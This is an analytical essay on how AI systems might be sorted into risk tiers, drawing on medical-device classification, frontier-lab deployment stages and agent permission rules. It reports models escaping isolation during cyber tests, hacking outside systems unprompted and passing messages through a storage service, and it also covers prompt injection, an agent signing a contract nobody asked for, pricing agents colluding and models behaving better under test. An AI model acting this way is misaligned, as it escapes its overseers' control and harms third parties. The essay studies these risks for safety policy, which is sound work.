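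Elsewhere, access may have little to do with capability. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced. Of those it classified as potentially dangerous, 61.5 percent were fully open-source, so anyone could download them. The survey found no correlation between how useful a tool would be for misuse and how hard it was to get. For these tools, a capability tier would provide no safeguard unless somebody also controlled access, and nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

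### From research to staff to public

Releasing a model gradually is an older way to limit exposure. In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in four sizes over nine months while watching for misuse. Its current system also covers the time before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The details below come from a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

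| Stage | Who uses the model | What the model can reach | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers | An isolated computing environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, for ordinary work | The internet, the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | People and organizations generally | A much wider range of tasks and settings | Alignment, classifiers and investigation after the fact |

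Alignment here means training the model to behave as its developers intend. Classifiers are automatic filters that block dangerous requests and actions. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model can move to the next stage.

The first move takes the model out of isolation and into internal use. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk, since the model's actions can then affect the company's own systems directly. Before the move, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security limits and whether monitors can follow what it is doing. One test replays records of past sessions with Codex, the company's coding tool, to see how the new model would have behaved. OpenAI also applies the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons to staff use as it will to public use. Before external deployment, OpenAI runs more tests, brings in outside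 testers for its most capable models, and reviews the alerts from the internal stage.

The research stage has the fewest users and the strictest containment, for which OpenAI gives three reasons. Models in research haven't finished their safety training. Researchers sometimes run them in larger configurations than any customer would, such as the 10,000 agents that worked together on the Navier-Stokes problem in mathematics. Training also involves huge numbers of actions that no person looks at individually.

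Biosafety follows similar reasoning. A laboratory contains an organism even when no patient is nearby, because staff and neighbors are at risk if it escapes. At release, the question becomes more like Spaulding's, which is what the model will touch. But sterilization does everything disinfection does and more, whereas the safeguards at release differ from those in research, because OpenAI has to give up isolation, the main research safeguard, when the model is deployed.

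OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, also proposes a stronger form of review, in which developers complete structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). Ideally these would be full safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behavior that is hard to predict. For now the reviews are closer to a hospital's checklist than to a sterility assurance level, which gives a specific chance of failure.

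### A model with no users

The best argument for starting with capability is an accident before release. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models ran with reduced safeguards so that the tests would show their full ability. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to target it.

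The main cause was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. According to 日本時事新聞, it wrote files to an internal service for storing software components. Agents that were supposed to be separate used those files to exchange messages, and the models reached the internet through the same service.

A rule based on use would hardly have applied to this model, which had no customers and no intended purpose outside the laboratory. The EU AI Act's use-based tiers generally don't cover systems that a company is still developing in-house. A capability threshold can apply from the first day of training, and OpenAI's Critical threshold is written to do so. The World Internet Conference report also recommends setting capability thresholds before deployment wherever harm might be widespread and hard to reverse, and keeping the option of shutting the system down.

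The accident also raises a problem for capability tiers, because it happened while OpenAI was measuring a capability. Hospital staff can classify a scalpel without doing anything dangerous, but finding out whether a model can attack well-protected systems may require letting it try with some of the usual safeguards off. A regulator who relies on capability thresholds therefore needs rules for the tests as well as for the models that reach those thresholds.

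OpenAI concluded that isolated computing environments alone can't contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). It has since cut training off from the internet and built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. On September 20, another model in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

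### Can anyone measure a threshold?

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo summarizing discussion at an Oxford workshop, explains why companies rely on capability tests. The tests are fairly simple to run and don't require an estimate of how likely a disaster is. But they have serious limits. A model may be brilliant at one step of a dangerous task and poor at the next, and a single score hides that difference. A test also gives only a lower bound on a model's capability, because someone may later get more out of the same model with better tools or prompts.

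In its governance framework, OpenAI treats a test result as a lower bound on a model's ability. Its tests measure stand-ins for the dangerous ability, so a low score can help show that a model is below a threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has crossed it. OpenAI has sometimes assumed that a model crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. The final decision is a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. That is probably unavoidable, but two careful committees could reach different decisions from the same evidence.

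Biology shows how far apart the evidence can be. OpenAI's Tier 2 for weapons depends on whether a model gives a novice meaningful help. Chan and colleagues describe several attempts to measure such help:

- In an OpenAI study with 100 participants, GPT-4 made at most a slight difference, too small to distinguish from chance, compared with the internet alone.
- In a randomized trial with 153 participants, access to models from mid-2025 didn't significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks related to making a virus, though they got somewhat further on intermediate steps.
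- In a 2026 study of tasks done on a computer, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet.
- On a test of troubleshooting in virology, the leading model scored 43.8 percent and expert virologists scored 22.1 percent in their own specialties.

The laboratory trial alone might suggest Tier 1 for those models, but the computer tasks and the virology test point to Tier 2. Hands-on trials are better evidence about making a weapon, because much of the difficulty is physical, but they are slow and the models have improved greatly since mid-2025. According to one later analysis, such trials also exaggerate how much practical know-how a novice needs. Assuming that the models have crossed the threshold seems reasonable here, since underestimating them could lead to deaths, while overestimating them would cause some inconvenience.

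OpenAI measures novices' gains against the tools available in 2021. If it used today's tools as the baseline, each new model would look only a little more dangerous than the last, and the combined increase could pass the threshold without any single model appearing to cross it.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the broader problem as a gap between tests and reality. A model's performance before release doesn't reliably predict what it will do in the world. Some models can also tell when someone is testing them and may behave better as a result, a problem that doesn't arise when inspecting a used endoscope.

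### Tiers based on expected harm

Caputo and colleagues prefer tiers based on expected harm, meaning how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. In their illustration, society might accept an 85 percent chance of a minor harm but not a 95 percent chance, and a 1 percent chance of a serious harm but not a 5 percent chance. To estimate such figures, a company has to consider what the model can do, who will use it, and what defenses exist. Where numbers aren't possible, the workshop recommends tiers based on scenarios. It recommends tiers based on capability, the method companies use most, only when scenarios don't work either.

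Cyberattacks may be the easiest risk to start with. Organizations already report incidents, and minor attacks on weak targets should appear before major attacks on strong ones, so analysts would have data to correct their estimates. For loss of control, possible outcomes vary so widely that any estimate would be little more than a guess.

Tiering by expected harm would make exposure part of the tier, so Fable and Mythos could have different tiers. But it would also bring back the problem with Canada's mitigation points. The workshop allows some safeguards to lower a system's tier, so a company that overestimates its safeguards would put its system in too low a tier. Keeping the capability tier separate from the decision about access avoids this, because a model like Astra stays Critical however good its filters are.

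### Rules the companies can rewrite

Caputo and colleagues call the choice of risk levels an important political question that governments have so far left mostly to the companies. Companies that set their own thresholds can also change them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August, when Astra was close to the Critical threshold.

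A company can rewrite its thresholds without weakening its safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* linked the Hugging Face accident and the early evidence about Astra to stronger monitoring and security during development, and Constantin put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 percent. Two weeks later, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical. Thresholds written in 2023 or 2025 were partly guesses about models that didn't exist yet, and a company that could never correct them would be stuck with its early mistakes.

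CDC doesn't sell the medical devices its advice covers, and it kept Spaulding's categories when it revised that advice. An AI company can change the threshold, the safeguards and the consequences all at once, often while it has a product waiting for release. It can also reorganize the people who do the measuring. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI denied this and said that its specialists in biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement all report to its head of safety. Neither the newspaper nor OpenAI disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for biology and cybersecurity.

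The law limits this freedom a little. California and the EU require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which makes changes easier to notice, but the company still chooses most of what goes into it. The company's own tier also doesn't always determine who can use a model, because governments can intervene directly. Gangwar notes that earlier Fable and Mythos models were withdrawn because of government directives.

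## Can AI agents be tiered by what they can reach?

Capability thresholds cover what a model could do if nothing stopped it. A company that deploys a model usually can't change its capabilities, but it chooses which systems to connect the model to. An AI agent is a model that plans and carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser, a database or an email account. Someone has to give the agent access to each tool, and with it permission to read certain data and make certain changes.

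An agent's permissions are the closest AI counterpart to tissue contact, because a company can list them before the agent acts. They also limit harm regardless of the model's abilities, since an agent with no way to make payments can't pay a fraudster.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is what its tools and permissions allow it to do, from its autonomy, which is how far it decides for itself what to do. A programming agent that can search and read files without asking anyone, but can't change them, has a small action-space and a fair amount of autonomy. Sorting agents by contact means sorting them by action-space. That works less well for computer-use agents, because a single permission, to operate a screen, mouse and keyboard, lets them do almost anything a person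 could do with those tools.

### Hostile instructions in ordinary material

Much of the interest in permissions comes from an attack called prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a document, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term, explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that a language model receives its user's request and the material it reads as one sequence of text, so it can't reliably tell which instructions to trust.

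*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 30 agents on 1,054 cases, in which attacks on an agent built on GPT-4 succeeded about one time in four. GPT-4 is an old model, so the rate for current agents may be quite different. But even a low rate may be too high. Willison considers a filter that catches 95 percent of attacks a failure by the standards of web security. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, an attacker who sent 50 differently worded emails would have a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

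Rules based on permissions limit what a hijacked agent can do, on the assumption that some attacks will get through. Hospitals similarly treat every used instrument as contaminated.

### No more than two out of three

Willison's "lethal trifecta" combines three permissions: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the user's data and send it to the attacker. Willison's example is a tool that connected agents to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The tool let an agent read public issue reports, which anyone can write. It also let the agent read private code repositories and propose code changes in a way that leaked their contents.

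Meta turned this warning into a design rule. According to Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Meta's third property is broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers an attacker who wants to delete files rather than steal them. If a task needs all three properties, the agent's actions must have a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta applies the rule to a hypothetical email assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies.

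| Property removed | Change to the assistant | Effect on a hostile email |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads mail only from trusted senders | The email never reaches the agent |
| Private data | It runs in a test environment without the real inbox | The agent may obey, but has nothing sensitive to steal |
| Outward action | It sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person checks the draft | The agent may collect data, but can't send it to the attacker |

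Closing off an agent's outward actions takes some care. Meta's travel assistant reads the web and has access to the user's personal details, so the user has to confirm every booking. The assistant also can't open web addresses it has composed itself, because an address can carry stolen data to whoever runs the site. Willison points out that loading an image can do the same.

A developer can apply the Rule of Two from a list of an agent's tools, without measuring how capable the model is or how often attacks on it succeed. In this respect it is the closest existing AI rule to Spaulding's. It sorts agents into only two classes, those that may run alone and those that need supervision.

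But Meta's rule deals only with prompt injection, and Meta warns that it doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes. In one of Meta's examples, a programming agent with access to live company systems may run unsupervised if it reads only trusted material. The agent complies because it has only two of the three properties, but it could still delete the wrong database by mistake.

### Can anyone undo the action?

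Singapore's framework deals with mistakes as well as attacks. The government launched it at Davos in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), and the May version includes feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is guidance for organizations that use agents, and it leaves them to set their own tiers.

IMDA lists factors that make a failure worse, including access to sensitive data, write access rather than read-only access, and irreversible actions. For example, an agent can rebook a meeting it scheduled at the wrong time, but it can't unsend an email to a customer. Access to outside systems counts both as a source of harm and as something that makes harm more likely, because an agent can leak data to those systems and pick up hostile instructions from them.

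The safeguards IMDA recommends follow from these factors. It advises companies to give an agent only the tools and data its task requires, and to use technical controls to block forbidden tools instead of telling the agent not to use them. It also advises against letting employees give an agent more access than they have themselves, and recommends human approval before irreversible steps such as deleting data, sending messages or making payments.

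One case study in the framework comes from Dayos, a Singapore company that uses an agent to handle internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the user confirms, with audits of a sample every two weeks |
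| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the list of accounts | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, changes to permissions, releases of new software | Nothing |

This scheme is practical. It sorts actions instead of whole agents, so one risky task doesn't put the agent's other work in the top tier. But the boundary between tiers isn't clear. Granting an access request normally changes somebody's permissions, which would make it both Tier 1 and Tier 3. The claim that every Tier 1 action is reversible is also doubtful. Dayos can withdraw access it granted by mistake, but the person may already have read the information.

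OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) deals with this problem directly. OpenAI notes that reading sensitive data may change nothing in a system, yet disclosure can't always be undone. It suggests comparing agents on three measures:

- the reachable surface, meaning the data, systems and destinations the agent can get to and what it can do there
- the effective blast radius, the harm still possible once controls are in force
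- the maximum completed effect, the most serious thing the agent can finish before someone or something else has to make an independent decision

The last measure is the most useful for tiering. An agent that drafts a payment and an agent that sends it may use the same bank connection, but only the second can complete the transfer alone.

Syed and colleagues also use reversibility to define four tiers, from "critical" (irreversible harm) to "low" (easily checked output), but they illustrate the tiers mainly with fields and tasks. They list healthcare as critical and scheduling as moderate, so it is unclear which tier applies to an agent that schedules hospital appointments. IMDA cites wrongly booked medical appointments as an example of an error that could affect a patient's health.

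### Twelve scores and one tier

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) gives a more detailed scheme. A company scores its agent 1, 2 or 3 on each of twelve dimensions, and the scores put the agent in one of three tiers. The last column of the table shows Liu and colleagues' scores for a typical tool-using agent, such as one that queries databases and calls outside services while a person monitors it.

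| Dimension | A score of 1 means | A score of 3 means | Tool-using agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person is involved in every action | No real-time oversight | 2 |
| Decision scope | A single task | The whole enterprise | 2 |
| Temporal coupling | Separate actions | Continuous feedback loops | 2 |
| Action authority | Reading or advising only | Carrying out whole transactions | 2 |
| System reach | One internal system | Third-party systems or several domains | 3 |
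| Blast radius | One user or a small group | The whole enterprise or the public | 2 |
| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory | 2 |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Irreversible or cascading | 2 |
| Control authority | Works alone | Directs fleets of agents | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Public data | Regulated or most valuable data | 2 |
| Aggregation risk | Doesn't combine data | Combines data across sessions, or infers new facts | 2 |
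| Data egress | Constrained outputs | Several tools or external paths | 3 |

The company then averages the scores over the dimensions that apply:

average = total points / number of dimensions = 25 / 12 ≈ 2.08

An agent belongs in Tier 1 if every score is 1, and in Tier 2 if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5. Any score of 3 puts it in Tier 3, as does full autonomy on a separate five-level scale. Liu and colleagues call this the "critical dimension" approach. The tool-using agent has two scores of 3, so it is in Tier 3. The recommended controls for that tier include outside validation, continuous monitoring, and perhaps board approval.

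Suppose the company wants a lower tier. Cutting the other ten scores to 1 would reduce the average to 16 / 12 ≈ 1.33, but the agent would stay in Tier 3. Confining the agent to internal systems and a few controlled outputs would reduce the two scores of 3 to 2. The average would be higher, at 23 / 12 ≈ 1.92, but the agent would drop to Tier 2.

The average never affects the tier. An average of 1.5 requires at least one score above 1, and that score has already put the agent in Tier 2 or 3. The highest score alone determines the tier, so eleven low scores cannot offset one high score. This makes the formula closer to Spaulding's rule, although it looks like Canada's point system.

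The drawback is that agents tend to end up in the upper tiers. Liu and colleagues classified seven typical agents, putting four in Tier 3, three in Tier 2 and none in Tier 1. Even a tool that only suggests the next line of code reached Tier 2, because it remembers the session and can see confidential code. Elsewhere in the paper, Liu and colleagues expect such tools to be in Tier 1.

When a single score can set an agent's tier, one scoring error can put the agent in the wrong tier. Liu and colleagues gave an agent that handles purchases and payments a 1 for action authority, although their table reserves 3 for agents that can carry out whole transactions. They also scored its memory as lasting only one session, although they describe it as keeping account history across sessions. Correcting either score would move the agent from Tier 2 to Tier 3.

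TrustX doesn't sort purely by reach, either. A research agent that reads only public web pages is in Tier 3 if it runs without supervision. None of the twelve dimensions covers untrusted input, the starting point of the Rule of Two. The framework lists prompt injection as an additional risk factor for programming assistants, but in the core framework such factors affect the recommended controls, not the tier.

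### A score for each kind of failure

Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, score vulnerabilities instead of agents. They grouped incidents from a public database into 29 kinds of failure, such as prompt injection, leaks of personal data and discriminatory results. They report sorting more than 1,200 incidents, but the counts in their table add up to 624.

CORTEX has five layers. The first turns likelihood (L) and impact (I), each on a scale up to 5, into a severity between 0 and 1:

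U = 1 − e^(−3 × L × I / 25)

The next three layers add five modifiers for the setting and the safeguards. The table shows the calculation for prompt injection in a public chatbot, with L = 5 and I = 4.

| Layer | Component | Weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Severity (U) | 0.35 | 0.909 | 0.318 |
| 2 | Sensitivity of the setting | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.105 |
| 2 | Level of regulation or oversight | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.113 |
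| 3 | Technical exposure | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.060 |
| 4 | Environmental exposure | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.070 |
| 4 | Risk left after safeguards | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.090 |
| | Total | 1.00 | | 0.756 |

A score of at least 0.85 is critical, 0.70 high, 0.50 moderate and 0.30 low, and anything lower is minimal. Prompt injection is therefore a high risk for this chatbot. The fifth layer repeatedly varies the inputs at random and recalculates the score. In 1,000 runs, 90 percent of the prompt injection scores were 0.771 or lower.

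Environmental exposure is the CORTEX component closest to contact in Spaulding's system. It rises when a system is open to the public, operates across borders or works in a critical field. But its default range is only 0.6 to 0.9 and its weight is 0.10, so moving from the least to the most exposed setting adds just 0.03 to the score. Prompt injection would score 0.746 in the least exposed setting and 0.776 in the most exposed, both of which are high. CORTEX also doesn't directly measure whether a system can send an email or make a payment, so it can help a company decide which weaknesses to fix first, but not which agents may run alone.

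### Has anyone validated these schemes?

Neither group reports testing its scoring scheme on real agents. Liu and colleagues scored imagined, typical deployments. They acknowledge that different people may score the same agent differently, but they didn't measure how often. The random runs in CORTEX show how much a score changes when its inputs vary within ranges that Muhammad and colleagues chose, but not whether failures with high scores do more harm than failures with low ones.

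The other rules have also had little testing. Syed and colleagues say nobody has yet validated the development process they propose for agents. Dayos uses its tiers every day and reports that replacing its old ticketing system saved $121,000 a year in license fees, but the case study gives no error rate.

The Rule of Two needs a trial less than the others do, because an attacker can't use an agent to steal data if the agent has no way to send anything out. It still needs tests of whether companies label their tools correctly and whether the blocks hold. A scoring scheme needs more evidence, because no similar argument shows that a weight should be 0.10 or that an agent with session memory belongs in a higher tier than one without.

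### Harmless alone, harmful together

Spaulding's rule can classify instruments one at a time, but an AI agent's permissions interact. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that can read sensitive data and send messages outside the company. Each permission may be reasonable on its own, but together they could let the agent leak the data. OpenAI recommends testing tools in combination for this reason.

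The number of tool combinations grows quickly. An agent with 20 tools has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible sets of three, more than most companies would test by hand. Under the Rule of Two, a developer only has to label each tool with the properties it gives the agent, then check whether all three labels appear. However, this check catches only the combination it was designed for.

A harmful combination can also include systems outside the agent. Suppose an agent can edit supplier records but can't make payments, and a separate program pays whatever account number is in the record. If text in a hostile invoice gets the agent to change the number, the program will send money to the wrong account. This is secondary contact, as with the duodenoscope and the bile duct. An assessor who looked only at the agent might give it a 2 for reversibility in TrustX, while one who followed the record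 to the payment program would give it a 3.

Permissions also don't account for the agent's assigned task. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a software subscription is about to lapse and renews it so that it can keep processing invoices. The vendor and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to sign a contract. OpenAI proposes tying an agent's authority to its task and requiring separate approval for new commitments. That would probably prevent the renewal, but someone would have to define each task precisely enough for software to enforce the definition.

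### Agents that call other agents

Companies often split work between several agents, each with its own permissions. Liu and colleagues give the whole group the highest tier of any member. Stanford University's *AI Security Framework (AISF)* has a similar rule. It sorts agents into three categories, depending on whether they act for one person, for a department, or for the university in front of outsiders. The highest category in a chain of agents applies to the whole chain. An agent's category determines which controls it needs. Whether it gets a full security review depends instead on its risk level and on whether it uses an outside supplier's AI that Stanford hasn't approved.

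Taking the highest tier in a chain of agents is sensible, but it misses dangers that arise only when the agents are connected. For example, one agent might browse the web without access to private data, while another handles customer records, sends email and reads only trusted material. Each complies with the Rule of Two. If the first passes its summaries to the second, content from a hostile web page can reach the second as well. The chain then has all three of the rule's properties, although neither agent's permissions have changed.

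A better rule would treat a chain of agents as one agent with all their permissions combined. To apply it, a company has to know which agents exchange information. IMDA recommends taint tracing, or mapping every path untrusted data could take through a system. The map may miss some paths, such as the one OpenAI's agents used to exchange messages in the July 2026 accident.

Some harms wouldn't appear on a map of one company's systems. IMDA warns that pricing agents at competing firms could watch each other's prices and settle on higher ones without being told to collude. Each agent would need only permission to read public prices and set its own.

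### Permissions that change

A colonoscope touches the same tissue throughout its working life, but what an AI agent can reach can change while it is in use. OpenAI points out that a connection that can only read data today may gain write access after a software update. IMDA says that current access systems mostly grant fixed permissions, while agents doing complex work may need permissions that vary with the task and its risk.

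One reply is to reclassify the agent whenever its reach changes. Stanford requires this when an agent gains new data, tools or write permissions, when its audience changes, when its owner replaces the underlying model, or after an incident or near miss. But somebody has to notice the change, and an outside supplier may make it without telling the university. OpenAI's version is safer because it blocks any new action until the person responsible has reviewed it, so the agent can't use the action even if nobody notices the update.

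Another reply is to keep permissions fixed, at least for a session. Meta allows a limited exception in which an agent can browse the web without private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. That ability can't be restored afterward because any hostile text the agent has read is still in its working memory, and the agent would then combine exposure to that text with internal access and a way to communicate.

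The pharmaceutical company MSD, another of IMDA's case studies, confines agents built into suppliers' software to that software by default. Such limits make an agent's class more stable but the agent less useful. OpenAI warns that if controls obstruct legitimate work, employees may turn to tools with weaker oversight.

A fixed list of permissions is a reliable guide to an agent's reach only if the agent can't get around the controls that enforce it. In the July accident, the agent did get around them. Whether an agent can do this depends partly on how capable its model is, so a company that replaces the model may need to reclassify the agent even if its permissions stay the same.

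## What happens when one AI system has many uses?

A chatbot with no tools can only send text to the person using it, so a list of its permissions would be very short. Yet within an hour that person might ask it to draft an email, ask whether a rash looks serious, and then write that they no longer want to live. A hospital can classify a blood pressure cuff once because the cuff stays on the skin, but nobody can say in advance what a chatbot's next answer will be about.

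### Who decides what a product is for?

Regulators have mostly dealt with this by relying on the maker's intended purpose, as medical device law has for decades. An American company tells the FDA what its device is for, and the FDA judges the device for that use. A doctor may then use it for something else, which is called off-label use. The company can't promote the new use without going back to the FDA, which can also check the advertising and design for signs that the company intended that use. Under a 2021 rule, however, a company doesn't count as intending a use just because it knows that doctors have adopted it.

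Off-label use is tolerable largely because the decision is made by a doctor who knows the patient and can lose their license over a bad decision. When someone asks a chatbot about chest pain, no professional is involved.

In Europe, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a medical device already on sale takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. Article 25 of the AI Act has a similar rule. If a company changes the purpose of an AI system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk, the company legally becomes its provider and must meet a provider's duties. The original maker must help with information and technical access, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

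Suppose a recruitment firm builds a CV-ranking product on top of a general chatbot and sells it to employers. Hiring is one of the fields in Annex III, so the firm takes on the high-risk duties. That seems fair, since the firm chose the purpose and earns the money. The rule works less well when a manager pastes ten CVs into an ordinary chat window and asks for the best three. The manager's employer has arguably changed the chatbot's purpose, but there is no new product or instructions, and probably nobody outside the office knows.

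Asking about a symptom at home doesn't trigger the EU AI Act's high-risk rules, because ordinary health questions aren't on the Annex III list and the Act's duties for users exclude personal, non-professional use. The high-risk rules require makers to plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but only once a system is in the high-risk tier, and foreseeable misuse can't move a system into that tier.

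A company can also move a product toward a sensitive use while describing it modestly. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced in July that American users could connect their medical records and Apple Health data to get more personal answers. OpenAI first described the feature in January and said it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI may well mean that, but people who upload blood test results often want to know what is wrong with them.

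### What people ask

*OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures, based on a language model's sorting of a million consumer ChatGPT requests a month by topic. The table shows some of the shares that Rijo (2026) reported in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*.

| Topic | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
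| Practical guidance, including tutoring and health | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Programming, math and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |

Over the same period, the share of requests related to work fell from 51.6 to 32.2 percent. A regulator who classified ChatGPT by its main use would have called it a writing tool in 2024 and an adviser from March 2025, when practical guidance became the most common use and remained so. The sample leaves out business accounts and anyone under 18, two groups that regulators worry about.

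OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported that more than 5 percent of all ChatGPT messages were about health care. One in four weekly users asked about it each week, and more than 40 million people asked every day.

Fewer people look for emotional support, though it is more common among the young. *AI as a secret confidant* (O'Sullivan, 2026) summarizes a Pew survey in which 10 percent of American adults, and 20 percent of those under 30, said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Only 4 percent of adults used them for company. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, 68 percent had asked it for advice and 82 percent had used it to look up information. Because the two surveys covered different ages and countries,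 the difference in their companionship figures doesn't show a trend.

Conversations about suicide are a small share of the total. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users at the time, that was about 1.2 million people a week, according to the Australian Psychological Society. About 560,000 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a newer estimate. ChatGPT now has more than a billion weekly users, so if the rate has held, about 1.5 million people a week would show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. These are estimates of how many people were in distress, not how many the chatbot harmed, and it may have helped many of them.

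Innovating for the Public Good (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, measured errors in voting information by putting common Google searches to seven AI services before the US midterms. In October, 13.9 percent of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 percent could have misled a voter, for example by causing them to miss a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports Anthropic's reply that some of Claude's safeguards may have been off because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the ordinary website. If Anthropic is right, the same model was safer in one deployment than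 in another.

### A small risk, a billion times a day

Spaulding's rule depends on what could happen in a single use. For a product with a billion users, the number of uses matters too:

expected harms = chance of harm per use × number of uses

The figures in this example are invented. Assume that the harms are equally serious, and count each conversation as one use.

| | General assistant | Specialist tool |
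|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm per use | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Uses per day | 1,000,000,000 | 100 |
| Expected harms per day | 1,000 | 0.1 |

The specialist tool is a thousand times as dangerous per use, so tiering by harm per use would place it far above the assistant. But the tool harms someone about once every ten days, while the assistant harms a thousand people every day.

Hospitals can decide whether reprocessing a device is worthwhile without counting its uses, because they pay for reprocessing every time. A hospital that operates twice as often spends twice as much on sterilizing scalpels and prevents about twice as many infections. With many AI safeguards, however, a company pays once to test or retrain a model, and every later conversation benefits.

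Suppose each company in the example could halve its harms by spending $10 million a year. The maker of the assistant would prevent 182,500 harms a year, at about $55 each. The maker of the specialist tool would prevent about 18, at roughly $550,000 each. A rule based only on harm per use would require the spending from the maker of the specialist tool, even though the same money would prevent far more harms if the maker of the assistant spent it.

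Sorting by total harm alone would also be a mistake. A patient whose doctor relies on the specialist tool faces a thousand times the risk, and can reasonably expect protection however few other patients there are. So it makes more sense to set minimum safeguards based on harm per use and add more as the product's use grows. The Australian trial on shared hospital equipment suggests that even low-risk items can deserve extra care when many patients touch them.

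Large systems also make the same mistake many times. A chatbot that has the wrong voter registration deadline for a district may give it to everyone there who asks, whereas two blood pressure cuffs carry different microbes. The average chance of harm per use could be tiny over a year even if the harm is concentrated in one place in the week before an election.

Some European rules take the number of users into account. The Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Commission can consider the number of users, among other factors, when it decides whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Neither count affects whether a particular use is high-risk under Annex III.

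### Classing the product by its worst use

One remedy is to give the whole product the tier of the most dangerous thing people might do with it. Similarly, under the EU's medical device rules, a device that isn't mainly for one part of the body takes the class of its most critical specified use. That rule is manageable because the maker specifies a finite list of uses.

Tiering by foreseeable use would put every general assistant in the top tier, because people will foreseeably use a chatbot to rank job applicants, grade essays, interpret scans and talk about suicide. The tiers would no longer separate one assistant from another, and they would impose safeguards on many conversations that don't need them. OpenAI estimates that 0.05 percent of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, according to Cyber Daily. A restriction designed for those messages but applied to every message would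 burden 1,999 others for each one it was meant for.

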